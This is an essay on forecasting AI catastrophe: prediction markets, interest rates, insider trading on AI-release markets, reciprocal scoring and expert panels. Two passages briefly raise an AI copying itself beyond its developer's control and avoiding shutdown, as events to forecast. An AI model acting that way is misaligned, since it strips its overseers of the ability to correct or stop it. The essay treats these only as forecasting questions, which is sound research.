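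Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively, and that people who took their pessimism seriously obviously would. This follows only for people who confidently expect the end soon. Someone who gives doom by 2030 a 10% chance would expect to repay $306 on that $250 loan, and would still owe the money in the other 90% of cases. The expected repayment is below $250 only if the chance of doom is above about 26%. Many people who worry about AI think the risk is much lower than that, or expect it later.

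Another commenter described an older bet. In 2008 the commenter paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds an unaligned superintelligence and the world isn't destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to profit only if he thinks the chance of that outcome is below 1%. This bet is more informative than the ones with Caplan because it concerns what happens once superintelligence exists, which is where Yudkowsky and his critics disagree most. It has no deadline, though, and if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, Yudkowsky keeps the $10 even though his prediction was never tested.

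### Refuge tickets and near misses

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a different way to make a bet on disaster worth winning. People would trade tickets to a refuge where some of them might survive. A ticket would have little use in ordinary times but would be very valuable in a disaster, so its price should rise with the perceived risk.

The price would depend on much more than the risk. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance of a disaster, that the refuge would save them in half of such cases, and that being saved is worth $5 million to them. The ticket is worth

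0.01 × 0.5 × $5 million = $25,000

A buyer who thinks a disaster is 10% likely, but that the refuge would work only one time in 20, would pay the same $25,000. This matters especially for AI, because a shelter might protect people from a nuclear winter, but anyone who expects a hostile superintelligence to search for survivors would pay almost nothing for a ticket, however likely they thought that disaster was. The buyer must also trust the owner to let ticket holders in.

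*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* accepts that tickets could partly solve the payment problem but raises another objection. Traders who underestimate the risk do better until the disaster comes, as do forecasters who ignore it, so a long period without a disaster would push the price toward those traders' estimates even though they are too low.

The essay proposes markets on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident at a biological laboratory. These events recur and people survive them, so traders lose money whether they are too relaxed or too worried. A comparable AI contract might pay if a system copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control before a given date. Such a market could give a good forecast of these incidents, but it would not show how often they lead to a catastrophe.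 A rise in reported incidents could also mean that companies had become better at noticing them.

### Interest rates as a forecast

If nobody can run a useful market on extinction, real interest rates might still reflect people's expectations about transformative AI, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They define transformative AI as AI that either makes the economy grow about ten times as fast, at around 30% a year, or kills everyone. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon. Less saving would leave less money to lend, so real interest rates would rise. Share prices are harder to interpret because fast growth could raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

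A standard approximation in economics shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth + yearly chance of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect 2% growth, the rate is about 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. A one-in-three chance of extinction within ten years would add about 4 percentage points.

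The 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% on March 31, 2026, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and nothing like the rate we would see if investors shared the views of people in San Francisco. He and his co-authors had argued in their original essay that the low rates of the time meant either that transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or that the markets were badly wrong.

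#### What a low rate rules out

The formula also implies that interest rates could reveal little about smaller or more distant risks. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, or about 0.04% a year. That would add about 0.04 percentage points to an interest rate, which is too little to notice.

Even a sizeable chance of transformative AI has only a modest effect on bond returns. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, within 30 years, AI will make a bond's payout worthless to them, because they are either dead or so rich that it hardly matters. They will pay 10% less for a 30-year bond, which, spread over 30 years, adds only 0.35 percentage points to its yearly return, or *yield*. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points.

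Halperin said that long-term rates had risen by about three percentage points since the worst of the Covid recession, probably because of monetary policy. If we didn't know the reason, a rise of that size could hide even the 50% chance. To infer a forecast from interest rates, we have to know what they would be without AI, which nobody can observe.

Halperin described the argument as a simple check that rules out 30% growth in the near future, and said an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. He thinks a rapid acceleration is possible in the longer run. People who expect AGI soon needn't expect 30% growth. The median Metaculus forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4%, although only 35 people had answered.

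#### Yields fell when new models came out

A more direct test is whether yields change when investors get news about AI. If good news about AI makes investors expect explosive growth, yields should rise. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

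Instead, US government bond yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates to estimate how often chance would produce such a large change. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they got about 4% for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% for 30 days.

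They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved earlier afterward. It did after 17 of them, and the fall in yields was concentrated around those. Around the other 13, the change in yields was smaller and could have been chance. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI and not to unrelated news.

In the simplest economic model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth, by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity), by 0.098 points. Both interpretations are odd, because they mean that good news about AI made investors expect less from it.

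An effect this large is also hard to believe if it lasts. Thirty permanent falls of 0.1 points would add up to three points, yet long-term real rates ended up unusually high. Other forces may have pushed them up, or the falls may have faded after the six weeks. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also found that long-term yields rose after releases of models that anyone can download and modify, so the combined effect of all AI releases may be smaller.

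#### Explanations that reverse the forecast

Economists have since shown how fast growth could coincide with low interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Households in the model differ in wealth. If AI replaces most labour, the gains may go to people who own shares, while people who depend on wages become poorer or more worried and want safe savings. We could therefore learn little from average growth about the people who buy bonds.

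The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents a different explanation by the economist Howard Kung and his co-authors. Faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on them.

Higher interest rates are also ambiguous evidence about transformative AI. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term yields might finally be rising because of AI spending. Companies borrow heavily to build data centres, which pushes up rates even if the data centres never lead to transformative AI.

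A believer in transformative AI can attribute a rise in real interest rates to expected growth, and a fall to anxious savers or safer government debt. Very high real rates across many countries would still be hard to explain without something like transformative AI, and their absence counts against the view that most investors confidently expect it. Rates within the normal range don't distinguish between a 2% chance of transformative AI and a 20% chance.

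#### Who would correct the price?

Investors who think interest rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds. But this bet has the same payment problem, because the profit is useless if it arrives when they are dead or when everyone is rich. They gain only if other people change their minds while the money is still useful.

An essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon discusses why doomers don't bet on doom. Some say they did, by buying Nvidia shares, but that is a bet on AI becoming important, not deadly. Someone who expects frightening signs before the end could buy contracts that pay if share prices crash, or bet on higher interest rates, but they might run out of money while waiting for others to agree. If the end comes with no warning, there is nothing to trade on, a point the blogger conceded to the doomers after changing his mind. In that case, a market can be efficient, in the sense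 that nobody knows how to profit from its mistakes, even though its prices give no information about the risk.

### Conditional markets

Governments need to know what would happen if they acted, more than how likely a disaster is overall. A *conditional market* seems to offer that information. Traders could bet on whether an AI accident will kill at least 10,000 people within ten years if the government enacts a pause on AI development. A second market would cover the case without a pause, as with Metaculus's paired questions, and the exchange would refund all trades in the market whose condition was not met. Enough people would survive such an accident for the exchange to pay the winners.

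Subtracting one price from the other can give the wrong sign for the effect of the pause, as with forecasts of disaster under different policies. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous and a 70% chance that it is fairly safe, and that a pause would halve the risk of the accident in both cases. Governments are much more likely to enact a pause if they see signs of danger, so the accident can be more likely when there is a pause than when there isn't.

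| | AI is dangerous | AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of a pause in this case | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of the accident with a pause | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of the accident without a pause | 20% | 2% |

The overall chance of a pause is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. If traders know everything in the table, the correct prices are

With a pause: (0.24 × 10% + 0.07 × 1%) / 0.31 = 8.0%

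Without a pause: (0.06 × 20% + 0.63 × 2%) / 0.69 = 3.6%

The pause appears to more than double the risk, although it actually halves it. Both prices are right, because a pause is evidence that AI is dangerous. To find the pause's effect, we would have to keep the 30% and 70% fixed in both calculations, which gives a risk of 3.7% with a pause and 7.4% without one.

More trading would not help, because the traders have made no mistake. One remedy is to make the decision at random. If a government decided by lottery whether to enact a pause, the decision would carry no information about the danger, and the two prices would be 3.7 and 7.4 cents. A company could make small choices this way, but no government is likely to decide on an AI pause by lottery.

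A more practical remedy is to ask again just before the decision, when the public knows what the government knows. If everybody can already see that AI is dangerous, the prices will be 10 and 20 cents, and the difference between them is the true effect. This fails if officials have secret evidence, such as safety test results.

Refunding trades when a market's condition isn't met also leaves traders little incentive to do research. If a pause has only a 3% chance, a trader who finds a 5-cent error can expect to gain 0.15 cents per contract, before subtracting lost interest. Asterisk reports that Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but the people who might use the forecasts haven't adopted them, and forecasters face serious technical obstacles.

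### Questions that suit a market

Markets work much better for events that have a date, a publicly known outcome and winners who will be alive to collect. One Polymarket contract on the release of Google's Gemini 3.0 attracted 3,568 traders and $6 million in trading, according to Struct. Its rules required public access. Access through an open waiting list counted, but closed tests and a product called Gemini 2.5 did not. Traders could therefore bet on Google's plans without having to define intelligence.

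Company finances make good forecasting questions because firms have to publish them. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* put a 66% chance on a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when its shares first went on sale to the public. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents, so any probability from 62.7% to 68.3% was a fair reading. Total trading across all the price ranges was only about $319,000, but an uncertainty of a few percentage points is small compared with the eightfold disagreement over extinction. Annual revenue would make an equally good question.

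Contracts can also be based on benchmark scores, if they name the test and who will run it. They can cover legislation too, because it is clear whether a bill has passed by a given date. Traders put $144 million into 196 contracts on US tariffs. Asterisk considers these the most valuable of the policy markets it reviewed, because businesses could act on the prices. Contracts on whether a particular AI bill will pass could help companies in the same way.

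A market's price can be a poor forecast even when the question has a checkable answer. Kalshi ran weekly contracts on Covid cases that averaged only $8,000 in trading. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, a contract on whether German cases would exceed a certain level cost 3 cents, and it resolved Yes. But small markets aren't always inaccurate. The *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), an archive of all trades on the exchange's first system, shows lower forecast errors in markets with a wider gap between the buying and selling prices. The paper suggests that these obscure markets attract specialists and few casual gamblers. In a market on an AI company's next product, some of the specialists may work for the company.

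### Insider trading on AI releases

In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee after concluding that the employee had used its confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI did not disclose the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the original report in Wired. The data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023. The positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, according to Gizmodo.

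Trades on Polymarket in December 2025 show how insider bets affect a forecast, although nobody has proved that insiders made these trades. A handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information's article *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

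In a much larger case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that a Google engineer used confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket in late 2025 (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* says that most of the money came from bets on Google's list of popular searches. The same account had reportedly made over $150,000 by predicting when Gemini 3.0 would come out. The engineer's lawyers asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

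Good timing alone doesn't prove that a trader had inside information. In November 2026 the analytics firm Bubblemaps flagged 16 new accounts that had made about $350,000 on Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang’s Nvidia Return* (2026) found public records of individual bets but no proof that the traders knew something in advance.

The suspicious trades on the GPT-5.2 contract almost certainly made its price before the release a more accurate forecast. The traders bought Yes, which pushes the price up or keeps it from falling, and the answer was Yes.

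The harm comes later, when other traders realise that some of the people they trade with are insiders. Suppose a release has an even chance of happening, and a Yes contract pays $1 if it does. A fifth of the traders know the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. If someone offers to sell Yes to anyone, 60% of the contracts they sell will pay out, because insiders buy only when the answer is Yes. The seller has to charge 60 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, someone offering to buy Yes from anyone can pay only 40 cents. Without insiders, both prices could be 50 cents. The gap makes trading expensive for outsiders who have done honest research, and some will leave. An employee with money at stake might also try to change the release date.

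Insiders make some markets look more accurate without making them better at long-range forecasting. They know what their company has decided to release next week, and their trades can reveal this a few days early. But nobody at OpenAI or Google has confidential information that settles when AGI will arrive or whether it will cause a catastrophe.

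## Judging forecasts before the outcome is known

People who have to choose between forecasts of a 0.38% and a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 need to decide before the outcome shows which forecast scores better. Researchers have therefore looked for things they can score sooner, such as how well forecasters predict each other's forecasts, or whether one person's probabilities are consistent with one another.

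### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters for predicting other forecasters. The organiser recruits people with good records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone forecasts the same question, and each person's penalty is

(their forecast − the other team's median forecast)²

The organiser can award prizes as soon as both teams have finished, even if the question is about 2100.

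A forecaster who thinks the other team is skilled and trying hard should expect that team's median forecast to be close to the truth. The best way to predict the median is therefore to research the question and give an honest estimate.

However, forecasters rewarded for agreeing can do just as well by agreeing on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because anyone who changed theirs alone would lose the prize. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one of the three always does the research, and expects careful research to lead to the same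 number.

The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would be settled by the end of the month, such as the price of oil and the number of new Covid cases in India. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third was entered in a lottery regardless of accuracy. The superforecasters answered the same questions.

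| Group | Typical error (0 is the lottery group's average; lower is better) | Typical time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on predicting superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

The people who predicted superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as those scored on outcomes, and both groups beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person gave, the people predicting superforecasters did slightly worse than those scored on outcomes.

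Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this wasn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting superforecasters' forecasts rather than those of another group like themselves. That gave them an unusually good reason to treat the target as a stand-in for the truth. Skilled forecasters might also be better at colluding.

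Part of the improvement may have come simply from telling people that accuracy pays. In another experiment that Lehmann describes, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but 47% when the researchers told them that honest answers would earn more, without explaining the scoring method. The second figure was close to the 44% donated by people who really had to give up the money.

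Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet. In one experiment with a simpler method, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than the truth, and they were less honest than people paid a flat fee.

#### When both teams make the same mistake

Reciprocal scoring can reward agreement on a wrong answer. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, but expects the other team's median to be 3%. Entering 3% gives the lowest expected penalty. If everyone on both teams reasons like this, they will all get excellent scores and the forecaster's 12% estimate will go unreported.

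A second study by Karger and colleagues shows that forecasters can agree with each other without being accurate. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many lives various Covid policies would save in the US. The teams ranked 13 policies and combinations of policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' combined median for US Covid deaths was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021.

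The policy rankings could still be right, and some later research supported parts of them. But the teams may have agreed because they read the same research. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that forecasters could match the best paper on Covid policies by finding it and copying its results.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that the other team probably lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Whoever finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median. In an anonymous survey after the Covid study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

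This method is particularly hard to apply to AI risk because careful research doesn't lead everyone to the same number. Someone could learn to predict that a panel of AI experts will say 3% without learning whether 3% is right. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommended trusting such scores only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict things that can be checked. They also suggested pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters would get some feedback within days and an objective score later.

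### Markets that settle without an outcome

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that uses its last forecast in place of the outcome. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each entry, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.

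If the last forecast is r, a participant who moved the market from p to q receives a payment proportional to

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A forecaster's score is the improvement in the log score over the previous forecast, averaged as if the event's probability equaled the market's final forecast. Someone who raises the forecast from 20% to 30% gains 0.082 if the final forecast is 40% and loses 0.080 if it is 10%. The market can also trade contracts, with each Yes contract paying 40 cents if the final forecast is 40%.

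Participants near the end could profit by misleading the person whose forecast determines their payment. The last k participants therefore get a flat fee, where k is large enough for later information to drown out any one person's lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof needs five conditions:

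- Participants are perfectly rational, care only about their average gain, and know this about each other.
- They start from the same beliefs about the event and about what evidence people might have, and know that they do.
- Any two different pieces of evidence that a participant might have would lead to different probabilities.
- Once we know whether the event happens, one participant's evidence tells us nothing more about another's.
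- Everyone has at least some minimum amount of useful evidence, but nobody's evidence is close to conclusive.

The number k can be large. Suppose each participant has one private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. The proof guarantees that a participant followed by at least 45 others should expect a final forecast within one percentage point of their own probability, whatever they report. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149 others. If k is 45 and the organiser wants about 50 scored participants on average, the market should have a 1 in 95 chance of closing after each entry.

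Other equilibria exist. For example, everyone could repeat the previous forecast, but they would then receive no reward from the scoring rule because nobody would have improved on it. Participants therefore have less reason to coordinate on an uninformative answer than they would under a system that only rewards matching answers.

The second and fourth conditions are the least realistic for AI. People who worry about extinction start from very different beliefs than people who don't, and many of them read the same papers. If a paper contains a mistake that nearly everyone accepts, the last forecast will probably contain it too, and the market will pay those who repeated it. Srinivasan and colleagues left tests of the market with real people to future work.

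Astral Codex Ten discusses a chain of five-year markets as another way to avoid waiting until 2100. Each market would pay according to the price of the next, and only the last would pay according to the outcome itself. Traders could also bet on whether the next price will fall within a narrow range, so someone who knew that a 50% price should be 52% might double their money in five years. But traders in each market would profit by predicting how the next generation would trade, and every price could be wrong if each generation expected the same mistake to continue.

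### Finding questions that would change people's minds

Researchers can look for earlier events that should change people's forecasts of the outcome. A question about such an event is often called a *crux*. It is hard to find events that are both informative and reasonably likely.

One standard measure of a question's *value of information* uses the log score. An honest forecaster who gives an event a probability of p has an expected log penalty of

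H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Suppose they think a catastrophe has a probability of u and an earlier warning event has a probability of c. They would change u to u₁ if the warning event happened and to u₀ if it didn't. The question's value is the expected fall in the penalty from learning the answer:

value = H(u) − c × H(u₁) − (1 − c) × H(u₀)

For example, a forecaster might think the chance of catastrophe is 2%. They give a warning event a 10% chance, and would change their forecast to 11% if it happened and 1% if it didn't. Learning whether it happens reduces their expected penalty from 0.098 to 0.085, or by 13%. A second event would raise their forecast to 50%, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Learning whether that event happens reduces the expected penalty by 1.3%. The largest possible reduction is 100%, which comes from learning whether the catastrophe itself will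 happen.

#### Conditional trees

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions about AI. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then which events would substantially change that estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

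Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their forecasts of extinction in response. One of the eight lacked the official title but had a comparable record. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

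| Question | Share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or services by 2030? | 3.55% |
| Best platform question: will an effort to align superintelligent AI succeed? | 0.28% |
| Second-best platform question: will a computer pass the Turing test in a famous bet? | 0.27% |

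The second question gives specific thresholds. For instance, it would resolve Yes if AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze the assets of at least 1% of its population for more than a year.

Questions that are nine times as informative are a big improvement, but the platforms weren't trying to find questions about extinction. Many people want to know when a computer will pass the Turing test, whether or not it tells them anything about extinction. The forecasters also had to guess, often very quickly, how they would react to events years in the future, and nobody yet knows whether they will react as they said. All eight forecasters were fairly sceptical about AI risk, and McCaslin and colleagues found some signs that more worried experts cared about different questions.

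By this measure, answering even the best question would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty. That question is also about a disaster, so the most useful answer would come after many people had died.

### Can the two sides agree on a test?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and on video calls, and looking for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The typical sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the typical worried participant for 31.

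The groups' median forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 started at 0.10% and 25% and ended at 0.12% and 20%. Many of the participants who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments. Both sides could summarise each other's case well, so a simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would worry them more than theoretical arguments had. The worried group would be reassured if several more years passed without such a finding. But the institute calculated that the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' forecasts, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of participants.

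Otherwise, the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The worried group's top questions tended to be about whether researchers could align AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs seeking power. Economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about, were weak tests. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds. That makes some sense, but it could also spread a mistake.

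Quite different results can produce the same average of 5%. Suppose the sceptics give a dangerous finding a 10% chance, the worried group gives it 60%, and the two groups would respond as follows.

| | Sceptics' risk of catastrophe | Worried group's risk of catastrophe | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points | 167 |
| Dangerous finding | 1% | 25% | 24 points | 25 |
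| No dangerous finding | 0.022% | 12.5% | 12.5 points | About 560 |

After a dangerous finding, the groups are further apart in percentage points but closer in ratio. If nothing is found, the opposite happens. So whether the evidence has brought them together depends on how we measure the gap. In governments' cost-benefit calculations, a change from 0.12% to 1% may matter more than one from 20% to 25%.

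Most of the real questions resolve in 2030, although the METR question could resolve Yes sooner.

Much of the disagreement concerned what happens after 2030. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, not far below the worried group's 40%. Questions that resolve by 2030 cannot directly test most of this disagreement.

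Readers disagreed about what the failure to persuade anyone meant. One commenter suggested that the worried side needs longer arguments because it is predicting something unprecedented, while sceptics can point to history. Another replied that this was probably true, but that a long argument that barely moves people with excellent forecasting records is probably not very good. The reply is fair, since explaining why the arguments are long doesn't make them more reliable. But the superforecasters earned their records on short-range questions, where history is usually a good guide.

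### Checking that probabilities fit together

Some mistakes can be found before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by then, at least one number is wrong, assuming the extinction would also happen within five years.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, a 20% chance of arriving from 2031 to 2040, and a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. The last number should be 50%, the sum of the first two. If the forecaster is willing to trade contracts that pay $1 at these prices, anyone can take money from them by selling them the contract on AGI by 2040 for 60 cents and buying the contracts on the two shorter periods from them for 30 and 20 cents. The forecaster loses 10 cents whether or not AGI arrives by 2040, because the payouts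 cancel out.

| When AGI arrives | Paid or received at the start | Received on the 2040 contract | Paid on the other contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | −10 cents | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| 2031 to 2040 | −10 cents | $1 | $1 | −10 cents |
| Later or never | −10 cents | 0 | 0 | −10 cents |

They lose 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*.

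The same mistake guarantees a worse Brier score than necessary. Changing the three forecasts to 33.3%, 23.3% and 56.7% makes them consistent and reduces the sum of their Brier scores by 0.0033 whatever happens, so we can make this small improvement before the outcome is known.

A forecaster's conditional and overall forecasts must also be consistent with each other. If a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% with AGI and 1% without it, their overall forecast must lie between those figures. An overall forecast of 4% implies a one-in-three chance of AGI, since 1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 1% = 4%. If they have said elsewhere that AGI has an 80% chance, at least one of the four figures must change. The movement test checks for a similar inconsistency in how someone revises a forecast over time.

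A group's medians can fail these checks even if every member is consistent. Suppose three people give AGI a 0%, 50% and 30% chance of arriving in the first period, and a 50%, 0% and 30% chance in the second. Their totals are 50%, 50% and 60%. The medians for the two periods are 30% each, which add up to 60%, but the median total is 50%. We should therefore check individual answers before concluding that a panel's members were inconsistent.

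However, a forecaster can be consistent whether they give extinction a 99% chance or a 0% chance. Checking for consistency can reveal that a forecaster has made a mistake, but not which of two consistent forecasters is closer to the truth.

### Asking the same panel again

In 2022, the XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. If a different group of experts said 6% today, we wouldn't know whether experts had become less worried or the organisers had recruited a less worried group. Asking the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell which.

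The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Each monthly survey, or *wave*, covers a different subject, such as science, jobs or security. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry and think tanks.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 9, on major risks, in May and June 2026. It asked for forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts of a catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

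| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The forecasters' written explanations suggest that the difference arises partly because rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. As with other conditional forecasts, the difference doesn't show what a deliberate slowdown would achieve, and at least one column can never be scored.

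Wave 9 also included a more testable question, whether an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance of one by then. Many people would still be alive to score the forecast.

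Another question was when the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. That decision follows the question's wording, but a panelist who had predicted that governments would soon intervene might feel they deserved some credit.

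The panel can be scored on near-term questions like these, and several others will have answers soon. Experts expected people to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI has since contributed to the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

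The Forecasting Research Institute has only recently begun to repeat questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the first repetition, in wave 8, of a 2025 question about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Wave 10 was about benefits, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that panelists thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy and prevent more than a million deaths from disease.

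Summaries of a panel can mislead even when the data are sound. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), published by Good Judgment, which has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post on wave 5 for making superforecasters sound more confident about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. The institute also had to correct an error in its launch report about a question that asked panelists to predict other people's views, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* describe. The same mistake is easy to make with reciprocal questions, where a forecast that 30% of experts will choose a particular description of 2030 doesn't mean that the description has a 30% chance of being right.

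### Using AI to write and resolve questions

Interviewing experts and writing 75 good questions takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models could do some of it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does nearly all of it, though for short-range questions on general subjects.

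They gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and told them to research each one online and propose questions. The agents produced 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each was interesting, clear and possible to resolve automatically, and a final step removed duplicates. This left 1,499, with answers due between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

To resolve a question, three AI agents independently searched for the answer, and a fourth, using a different model, stepped in if they disagreed. An expert checked a random sample of 100 questions. The agents had given the wrong answer to two and had failed to annul another two. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%.

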